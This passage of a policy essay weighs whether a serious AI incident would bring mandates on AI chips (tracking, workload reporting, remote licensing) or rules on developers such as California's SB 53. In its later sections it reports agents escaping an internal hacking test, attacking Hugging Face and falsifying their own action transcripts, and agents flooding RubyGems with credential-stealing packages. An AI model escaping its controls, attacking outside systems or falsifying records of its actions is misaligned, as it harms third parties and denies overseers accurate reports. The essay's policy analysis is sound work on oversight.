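# Whether a major AI misuse or loss-of-control incident would produce AI chip mandates

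## Chip rules, model rules and how crises change policy

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for large AI models. Developers need tens of thousands of them to train a leading model, and a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design and make them. Because chips are physical, expensive and hard to copy, some researchers and legislators think they are the best point at which to regulate AI. Others would rather regulate the models and the companies behind them. No AI incident has yet caused mass casualties and forced governments to choose. The question is whether governments would impose legal requirements on chips if an AI system helped someone carry out a biological attack or a destructive cyberattack, or escaped its operators' control.

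Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, escapes its operator's control and disables hospital networks in several cities. The government could order the developer to shut the model down, which could work within hours if the developer still controls every copy. Or it could pass a law requiring every new AI chip to report its location. That law would apply to chip designers and take effect only as they sell new chips, so it would not stop the agent that had already escaped. Its supporters would be thinking of the next incident, and would want to know where large stocks of chips are before someone runs a dangerous system on them. The government could also do both, or leave chips and models alone and pay for better hospital security.

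### Three grades of chip mandate

A chip mandate is a legal requirement that sellers equip AI chips with a security or control feature. The three types of mandate differ in how much power they give a regulator. Tracking shows where chips are, workload reporting shows what they compute, and use control restricts or halts that computation.

Engineers call the underlying features hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any function in AI hardware that serves a policy goal, and counts network cards and switches as well as chips. These mechanisms do not always need new silicon. If a chip already has the right security features, an update to its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) may be enough. A change to the chip's design could take several years to reach production, while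 the installed base (the chips already sold) keeps growing. A firmware update could reach at least part of the installed base, which a rule on new chips would leave unchanged.

**Tracking.** The obvious way to locate a device is to have it read its own position from GPS satellites. This fails against anyone with a reason to cheat. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points to researchers who faked GPS signals for about $200, and adds that chips deep inside a data centre may not receive the signals at all. The paper favours timing instead. A trusted computer at a known place, a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that it holds in memory, which proves its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than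 light, so the delay sets a ceiling on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If a chip's reply reaches the server after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. A regulator could assume fibre and use the smaller radius, but an owner with a radio or satellite link might be able to keep the chip farther away and still reply in time. The 1,500 km limit holds for any link because no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum.

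A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. After some experiments with real delays, its researchers thought that the strict bound, which assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, would often leave honest owners unable to prove where their chips are, perhaps more than half the time. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one. With excellent coverage, the best algorithms bring the median error below 10 km.

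Export controls rarely need that precision, because the regulator mostly wants to rule out a country. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip meant to be in Malaysia. If it responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is roughly 2,000 km away. Ruling out a country is harder near its borders. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a chip must respond to a Seoul server in under 4 milliseconds to show that it is not in Qingdao. For Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km apart, the limit is under 0.7 milliseconds. In a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster, a physicist and member of the US Congress, described getting round this problem by putting a trusted electronic module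 close to the chips. A response within 10 microseconds would place a chip no more than 1.5 km from the module.

The secret key is the weak point, because an owner who extracts it can load it onto another machine in a permitted country, which will then answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. Even with this gap, tracking is cheap. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme for catching smuggled chips would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

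**Workload reporting** relies on meters in the chip that count some measure of activity, such as clock cycles, inside a protected area that the owner cannot easily alter. The chip signs the readings with its secret key, and a regulator who holds the matching public key can check that they came from that chip and that nobody changed them on the way. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. The simplest report gives only the total amount of computation. The second level classifies the work by whether it is AI and whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. The most ambitious version would let a developer prove facts about the model or its training data, for instance that the developer had run a certain safety test, without showing anyone the data.

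Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers to tell the US federal government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. The order relied on developers to report their own figures. Signed readings from the chips would let a government check those figures. A developer could still hide a training run by spreading it over several data centres or adding pointless computation, and a regulator who saw only some of the chips would get the total wrong.

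The best-developed idea for controlling the use of AI chips is offline licensing, in which a digital key, or licence, unlocks a set amount of computation. A meter counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows to a crawl until its owner obtains another licence. The issuer can therefore disable a chip by declining to renew its licence, without having to find the chip or send it a command. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the issuer signs every licence so that owners cannot forge one. Serial numbers rise with each new licence, so a chip can reject one it has already used. Each licence also names a single device, so it will not work on a second chip. Intel already uses a similar business model, selling licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

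Another form of use control limits how many chips can work together. Training a leading model requires very fast links between chips, so a manufacturer could seal a fixed group of chips into a pod with only slow connections to the outside, or build in a cap on connections that only a regulator could raise. These limits become much less effective as developers learn to train models across distant sites with slower links. Licensing and location checks are less affected by that change.

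The grades can also overlap. A chip that reports its location is a tracking device. If the chip is also instructed to stop working whenever it cannot prove that it is in a permitted country, which IAPS calls region locking, the same location check becomes use control. Opponents of tracking can therefore argue that it could lead to stronger controls, and supporters have had to specify limits. The Chip Security Act, a tracking bill before the US Congress, contains a clause stating that it does not require a kill switch or geofencing, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page from CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill.

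### Exported chips or all chips

A mandate's scope matters as much as its grade. A rule for exported chips puts a condition on sales abroad to stop smuggling, and does not apply to a chip in a Virginia data centre. A rule for all chips would cover that data centre too, and therefore the American companies that train and run most of the strongest models.

Chips inside the United States would be technically easier to track than exported ones, but tracking them would be harder to justify politically. IAPS classifies potential cheaters by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. An American technology company under domestic regulation has a lot to lose if it is caught tampering, so fairly basic protections would be enough. A shell company that moves chips to a forbidden buyer will spend far more to defeat the tracking mechanism, and a hostile state may not care who finds out.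 Politically, a rule for exports can draw on existing controls and an existing foreign adversary. A rule for all chips would need a new reason for the government to monitor its own companies' computers, and only a domestic incident would obviously provide one.

### Rules on models, and two kinds of incident

A model-level rule is a legal duty on those who develop or deploy an AI model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, describes the usual components without endorsing any bill: publication of safety practices, assessment by outside experts, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. Other proposals add required safeguards or an ability to shut a model down, which is where the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, gets its name. Lawmakers also have to decide which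 models a rule covers. Common thresholds are the amount of computation used in training and the number of users, both of which Bommasani and colleagues consider imperfect but necessary.

Model-level rules overlap with chip mandates. A developer's duty to disclose a training run is a model-level rule, but a chip that counts operations can help enforce it. The two kinds of rule differ in who has the legal duty and which object has to change.

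Model-level rules depend heavily on how a developer releases a model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host, who can watch for abuse and cut people off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own chips. The developer cannot recall those copies. In the hospital example, an order to shut down a closed model could stop its use. The same order for an open-weight model would remove the official copy but leave the downloaded ones.

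Incidents also come in two kinds. In a misuse incident, people use an AI system to do serious harm, as when a criminal group has one write the code for an attack on a power grid. In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts against the intentions of those running it and causes serious harm or a clear danger of it. O'Gara and colleagues also apply the term "loss of control" to companies and states gradually choosing to hand decisions over to AI to keep up with competitors. That process might do great damage, but theories of how crises change laws deal much more with events that happen at a specific time.

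### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known of these theories in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that problems, solutions and politics move in separate streams, each with its own timetable. Specialists develop solutions because they believe in them or because their jobs depend on them, often with no particular problem in mind. In a passage reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon borrows a line from three organisation theorists about "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer."

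In the same extracts, Kingdon describes how researchers, congressional staff and interest groups develop solutions. They propose ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings. They also draft bills, amend them after criticism and propose them again, often for years. Kingdon compares this to the "primeval soup" in which molecules combined before life began. Most ideas fail, and he likens the sorting to natural selection, in which only the ideas that meet certain criteria last.

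The political stream consists of the party balance, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, when a problem gains attention while a workable solution exists and the politics are favourable. The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, describes a window as a chance for advocates "to push their pet solutions", which captures Kingdon's meaning well. Windows close quickly, so someone who starts drafting when one opens will usually finish too late.

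Disasters can open a policy window, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland made this part of the theory more precise. Kingdon had used "focusing event" loosely, for disasters but also for powerful symbols and even a politician's personal experience. Birkland's 1997 definition, reproduced in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), is narrower. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, do harm or reveal possible future harm, affect or threaten a particular place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

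The definition fits some AI incidents better than others. An attack that blacks out a city for a week meets every criterion, and a near miss could also qualify because the definition includes events that reveal danger. A biological attack is harder to classify. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, despite its enormous effect on Congress and the press, because it built up over weeks and experts had expected something like it. An engineered outbreak might also begin with a slow rise in cases that look natural. The public might not learn that an AI system was behind it until months later, when Congress might already have put its effort into hospitals and vaccines.

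Attention does not guarantee a law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States draw just as much attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues argue that this is because opinion is already bitterly divided, so each side promotes its own account of the problem and the accounts block one another. They also cite research that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, and that change follows as experience of a problem accumulates. Much of what legislatures pass after a disaster only gives more money to existing programmes.

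The conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) criticises Birkland's own earlier work as too mechanical. That work treated a disaster as exposing the "real" problem, from which governments then learn. The paper argues that a large event soon becomes a symbol, and that people in the debate give it whatever meaning serves their aims. Advocates claim that their proposal would have prevented the disaster or reduced the harm. Opponents try to delay action until the alarm fades and the costs become clearer. As an example of how much the outcome can vary, Birkland cites the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which reopened arguments about nuclear power in the United States and Europe and led different countries to different conclusions.

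### What the theories predict for AI

These accounts suggest that after a major AI incident, legislators will tend to adopt a measure that someone has already drafted and that its advocates can plausibly present as the remedy. The measure's quality and the incident's technical cause matter less than they should, although the cause does limit what advocates can credibly claim.

This prediction is hard to test after the fact. Birkland admits that the theory explains events only in retrospect, and after any new law a determined reader could find an earlier draft and a story linking it to the incident. The prediction can be tested only if someone identifies, before an incident, which drafts exist and which kinds of incident each would suit. It would then count against the prediction if a government invented a wholly new kind of rule in the weeks after an attack, or passed over a finished bill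 that suited the incident for an unfinished one. Inaction would be less informative, because both theories allow for events that change nothing.

The chip mandate that is closest to ready would not suit every incident. Of the three grades, that is tracking. It already exists as a bill, software may be enough to deliver it, and engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, as Transformer reports. But its designers built it to catch smugglers. It would suit an attack run on diverted chips in a hostile country, but would be an odd response to an American company's agent running loose in an American data centre whose location is already known. Use control would suit the second case far better because it can stop the computation. However, O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing for AI chips as nascent in 2025, and factories were shipping growing numbers of chips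 without the feature. A legal duty on developers to be able to shut down their own closed models would address the same incident without a chip redesign.

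## The case that an incident would bring chip mandates

In the days after a serious AI incident, officials would know which companies make AI chips and where most of the large data centres are, but they might not know who had altered the model, how many copies existed or who was running them. People who expect or want chip mandates think this difference would matter a great deal to a government under pressure to act.

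*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the fullest version of the argument. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Anyone can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, so a government that tries to restrict them has to track down copies. The paper argues that compute is easier to control because governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies supply it. It recommends compute to policymakers as a tool but does not forecast that an incident would lead governments to use it, and its authors disagree about which policies would be desirable.

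### Four properties of compute

Large-scale AI is hard to hide, a property Sastry and colleagues call detectability. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues gave the example of a leading developer training on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could draw 70 megawatts. A site like that needs a major grid connection and a lot of cooling, and building it creates planning and electricity records. After an incident, a government could list most of the large sites on its own territory without any new technology. The list would also make tracking more useful, because officials could compare a chip's reported location with the one its owner had declared.

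Excludability means that a seller or a government can keep someone from using a chip. A manufacturer can refuse to ship one, and US export controls already rely on this. A freeze on new chip sales could begin within days, since it takes only an order to a few sellers, but chips already installed would keep running. Officials would have to enter the buildings that house those chips or rely on use control to shut them off. This is why use control appeals to people who worry about an AI system that nobody can stop.

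Compute is also easy to measure. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives a ceiling on the work they can have done. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, so 100,000 of them could reach about 10²⁰, the cluster size at which Executive Order 14110 required a report. A legislator drafting in a hurry can copy such a number into a bill, whereas there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. Workload reporting depends on being able to measure compute.

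The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, helps all three grades of mandate, because a handful of companies could put a required feature into nearly every new chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A rule could also leave other electronics alone, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, according to figures cited by O'Gara and colleagues. Buyers who disliked the rule would have few other suppliers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that chip production is a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing and that new factories take years to build, which in its view gives the United States more leverage. But the shortage could also work against a mandate, since any redesign that delayed production would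 be very expensive.

A chip rule also doesn't need the cooperation of the model's developer. In the hospital example, an order to shut the model down works only if the government can identify the developer, has authority over it and can trust what it says. The developer might be abroad, or a few anonymous people who altered someone else's model. A chip mandate puts the duty on the chip's designer and, for some features, on the data centre's owner. These are mostly large companies that officials can locate and fine. Even someone running an open-weight model needs chips, although a small model may need very few.

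Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models could be dangerous while using little compute, yet they recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls. If a group designed a pathogen with a specialised model trained on a few dozen chips, there would be no giant data centre to find, and the training run would fall far below any sensible threshold. A cyberattack by thousands of copies of a leading model would support the case for chip mandates much better.

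Governments can use the properties of compute without requiring new features in chips, as *Executive Order 14110* and export controls both did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares on-chip location checks with physical inspections, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras. Inspections could start immediately, so a government that wanted to act within weeks might send inspectors first, and a duty to admit them is not a chip mandate. On-chip features become more attractive when there are too many sites to visit, when the owner is in a country that refuses inspectors, or when officials want continuous information. The four properties make a strong case that governments would regulate compute after an incident, but a weaker case that they would require new features in chips.

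### Building the technology early

O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to develop hardware-enabled mechanisms now because chips take so long to design and produce that this research "cannot be purely reactive". They leave open whether governments should ever use these mechanisms, especially licensing and limits on cluster size, which they would reserve for cases where the risks warrant them. They argue that researchers cannot predict which policies will turn out to be desirable, so it is most productive to build tools that governments and developers can choose whether to use.

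The mechanisms would also be useful without an incident. If regulators could see what exported chips were doing, they might have less reason to extend export controls to more countries, and chip companies would gain customers. Nvidia could use the same technology to enforce its terms of service against buyers who link up cheap gaming chips for AI training. In Kingdon's terms, the mechanisms are a solution that could be attached to several problems. If companies had already adopted them for commercial reasons, Congress could much more easily require them after an incident.

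In 2024, James Petrie (one of O'Gara's co-authors) and other researchers proposed the most ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It adds a small second processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, checks the instructions and data going into and out of the main chip against a set of rules. The enclosure surrounds both processors, detects tampering, and can respond by erasing secret keys or disabling the chip. The designers want to publish the whole design so that a suspicious buyer or a rival government can check that it contains no back door.

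Suppose the rule is that no training run may exceed 10²⁷ operations unless the developer has a signed certificate from a safety test. The guarantee processor would count the operations locally, check for the certificate and stop the run if it was missing. Outsiders would not need to see the model or its data, and might receive only a signed statement that the chip had followed the rule. The design therefore combines workload reporting with use control.

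The guarantees are flexible because their owners can update the rules after the chips have left the factory. This could matter a great deal in a crisis, because legislators would not have to know in 2027 what they would want to prohibit in 2030. Once suitable chips were in data centres, a new rule could arrive as software, without the slow work of replacing hardware. But this only works if someone pays for the hardware before there is demand for it. The flexibility also gives a lot of power to whoever can authorise updates, and a later government could use it to load a rule that the designers would hate.

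Flexible guarantees are not close to ready. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attacks as an open problem, including attacks by states, which would have the resources to take chips apart in a laboratory. If a major incident happened soon, legislators would have to order the development of flexible guarantees before they could order their use.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed published picture of a world with strong chip mandates. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in July 2026. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended badly and reached a large audience that included Vice President JD Vance. In the new one, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any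 human, until 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, lists the chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would all register with the government and submit to inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Any data centre that trains AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and let someone verify that it was running the code it claimed. Eventually, cryptographic software in the chips would let either the United States or China halt them at any time. If that software were late, cruder kill switches would be used in the meantime.

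Registration and inspection serve the same purpose as tracking but require no new chip feature. The publication and verification rules amount to workload reporting. The halt is the strongest form of use control, because a foreign government could turn off American computers. All of these measures would apply to domestic chips as well as exported ones.

The plan includes the halt because the two governments don't trust each other. Both would keep building data centres during the deal, so if it collapsed they could race to superintelligence with far more compute than before. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July, Kokotajlo says that each country would either be able to disable the chips the other had added since the deal began, or build its new data centres in a third country, where the other could destroy them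 without starting a world war. By the plan's estimate, the initial verification hardware would cost several billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

They also estimate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Investigators would trace the chips through the size of data centres and the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous, which is one reason they don't want the slowdown to last indefinitely. If the world had ten million AI chips, that 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a training run of the size that O'Gara and colleagues described.

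### What opens the window in the scenario

In Kokotajlo's account, *Plan A* begins with AI companies continuing to grow through 2027 and 2028 and people starting to feel the effects on jobs, rather than with a biological attack or a rogue agent. AI then becomes the main topic of the 2028 presidential election. The two candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", according to a reader's comment quoting the scenario under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The new president then chooses among several plans in 2028 or 2029.

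Alexander's summary puts more weight on security. In it, several "Mythos moments" convince Washington that the situation is getting out of hand. The name comes from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company withheld from the public because of what it might be able to do. The pressure comes from the accumulation of these scares and from the fear that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down alone.

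This fits the research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which policy changes as experience of a problem builds up. It is weaker support for the idea that a single incident would produce a chip mandate. An attack might bring the scenario's timetable forward, but the scenario doesn't depend on one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the best argument that an incident could do much more, citing COVID-19 as a precedent in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In January 2020 almost nobody would have predicted months of lockdowns or trillions of dollars in cash payments, yet an American government that disliked both adopted them within weeks. Mowshowitz argues that proposals look hopelessly naive until the reasons for them become compelling. Alexander makes a similar point with the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and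 that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. COVID-19 is good evidence that governments will take extreme measures, but weaker evidence for chip mandates, because lockdowns and payments needed no new hardware.

In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests that both sides agree now on a list of triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and commit to taking a slowdown more seriously if enough of them occur. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept because they expect the triggers never to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone could get both sides to honor such a deal, since the AI industry has already pushed ahead after several events that people once regarded as red lines.

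### How likely the authors think it is

*AI 2040* puts the probability of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a slightly lower range of 3–15% for its individual authors. Both ranges are for a full deal between two rival powers. The chance of some chip mandate should be higher, because Congress could require chip tracking without a treaty, and tracking is already on Kokotajlo's list of near-term steps for the United States. The bill before Congress would be one way to require it.

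Alexander notes that even in the scenario, mainstream politicians are unwilling to consider its proposals until 2028–2029. By then, in the story, the government can no longer miss the approach of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Current politics partly supports this caution. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found in August that only two potential presidential candidates, both progressives, had expressed any support for pausing data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* nevertheless predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, although AI did not appear in Gallup's latest list of voters' concerns. If that prediction is right, politicians could seriously consider a mandate even without a disaster.

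Dave Friedman's main criticism is that the scenario tests its policy in a world where the political problem has already gone away. Kokotajlo acknowledged on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario simply assumes the government adopts the recommended policy. A real president would face Congress, the courts and the companies that own the data centres. China might also fully understand the danger and still refuse foreign inspectors. Friedman adds that the project's own assessment lists much of the core work on verification as not started or not on track, while the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. These criticisms are convincing about the grand bargain but much weaker against a national tracking rule, which needs neither China's consent nor most of the missing technology.

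### The surveillance objection

The main objection in principle concerns privacy. An AI chip mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and the arithmetic is much the same whether a model is designing vaccines or pathogens. A meter can count the operations but can't show what they are for. To find out, a monitor would have to examine the model, its data or people's conversations with it, all of which companies and users want to keep private. No known mechanism can identify dangerous computation without intruding on everyone else's work.

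Cryptographic proofs and guarantee processors are attempts to get around this, but someone has to specify the test or limit they check. A limit on size will stop harmless large projects and let through dangerous small ones. O'Gara and colleagues list privacy among the unsolved research problems and warn that careless designs could give governments a new way to watch their citizens.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer whose comments Mowshowitz also reproduces, thinks *Plan A* violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that *Plan A* is meant to prevent authoritarian rule but thinks its proposals would help to bring it about. Much of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Naam doubts that a sudden leap to superintelligence is possible, and without that danger the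 controls seem very restrictive for very little benefit. A severe loss-of-control incident could change some minds on this point, but a misuse incident might not, since a terrorist's use of a chatbot isn't evidence that AI can escape human control.

Alexander replies that the rules would resemble ordinary industrial licensing. The United States already requires manufacturers of controlled medicines, such as the anxiety drug Xanax, to register and accept inspections. Pharmacies must protect their stock and record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients find this very annoying, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. Alexander thinks chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. Alexander guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile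 of American industries for regulatory annoyance and raise prices by a few percent.

Chip mandates would mostly not affect ordinary computers. An H100 costs about $40,000, so people don't have them in their laptops, and *Plan A* estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Data centres that serve customers would also keep their users' conversations private. Alexander concedes that the plan would restrict freedom in one way, by prohibiting the training of new open-weight models after 2030.

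The comparison with medicines works well for registration, inspection and tracking. The government learns very little about anyone's private life from knowing that a chip is in a Virginia warehouse. The comparison works less well for workload reporting, because a drug inspector can count pills without reading the factory's research notes. It hardly works at all for use control, because American regulators cannot remotely shut down a Xanax factory and have not given China the ability to do so.

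Alexander also points out that the Trump administration introduced several demanding chip rules in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Sellers must check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, certify the physical security of the sites, and send chips to an independent laboratory that confirms their performance. The rules came without a disaster and, as far as Alexander could tell, without protest from the people who later called *Plan A* dystopian. That suggests governments can regulate chips more easily than the surveillance debate implies. But none of the January rules that Alexander lists requires a feature in the chip itself.

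## The case that an incident would bring rules on models and developers

People who expect model-level rules argue that legislators regulate whoever seems responsible for a disaster, and that after most AI incidents this would be a developer. If an AI agent disabled hospital networks in several cities, legislators and reporters would want to know whose agent it was, and in most cases it would be a company's. That company would have decided how to train the model and when to release it, and it would hold the records of what the model did. Nvidia might have designed the chips, but they would have worked as intended.

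The argument also applies to misuse. A terrorist who planned an attack with a chatbot would be far more to blame than the chatbot's developer, but terrorism is already illegal. A legislator who wanted to pass something new would look for someone who could have prevented the attack and would obey a new law, such as the developer.

The best recent example began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents from Anthropic also attacked outside websites. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with an executive order on 18 September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked state agencies how to require outside evaluations, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies, which would all be duties on developers.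 Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that included a kill switch.

More governments can regulate developers than can restrict chip exports. The federal government controls American exports, and Kuang considers new federal AI regulation unlikely while President Trump wants to speed up development. California, New York and the European Union do not control where Nvidia may ship its chips, but they can impose conditions on developers that do business with their residents. As long as the federal government does not act, the governments most willing to respond to an incident will be ones that can regulate developers more easily than chips.

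### How the laws work

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026), and the Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Congress has passed nothing comparable, though the AI Kill Switch Act is pending.

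Each law defines which models it covers. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" and have extra duties. New York uses the same two thresholds, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would have duties for it in Europe but not in California.

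Suppose a large developer is about to release a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. In California, it must already have published a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it reduces the risks, when it brings in outside experts and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, about any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. New York will require similar summaries, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

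Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework rather than having to pass specified tests, and California can fine it up to $1 million each time it fails to follow that framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. New York will fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The EU goes further by requiring developers to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any systemic risks.

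Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident has happened or having good reason to believe so, according to the New York State Senate's text. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU requires a report "without undue delay".

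Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws, which could weaken the political effect of a near miss. A focusing event, as Birkland defines it, becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time, but under these exemptions officials could learn of an escaped agent months before the public did. California will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

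The last step is an order to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials that power. In the hospital example, the Commission could order a closed model off the European market, while California could only wait for the developer's report and perhaps fine the developer.

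### What the laws missed

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much reporting requirements depend on definitions. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, examines it in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some falsified the transcripts of their actions. This is very close to what most people mean by loss of control, but California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report it.

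SB 53 counts a loss of control or the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts catastrophic harm, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence. SB 53 covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it is unclear whether the model mainly responsible did.

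OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI thinks this was largely luck. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, badly disrupts critical infrastructure, violates fundamental rights, or does serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects, and the agents had not damaged any. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but they are not binding.

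The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the model that behaved worst was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Another model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on sale on 9 July, which probably brought the incident within the law. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

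These gaps make it easier to predict what legislators would do next. LawAI has already drafted a list of changes to SB 53. Under these changes, a developer would have to report a model that gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one was hurt. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below 10²⁶ operations. The state could also demand records and testimony, and developers would have to keep evidence for five years. Most of these changes need only new wording in a law that already has an agency, a reporting form and a system of fines.

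### How quickly governments could act

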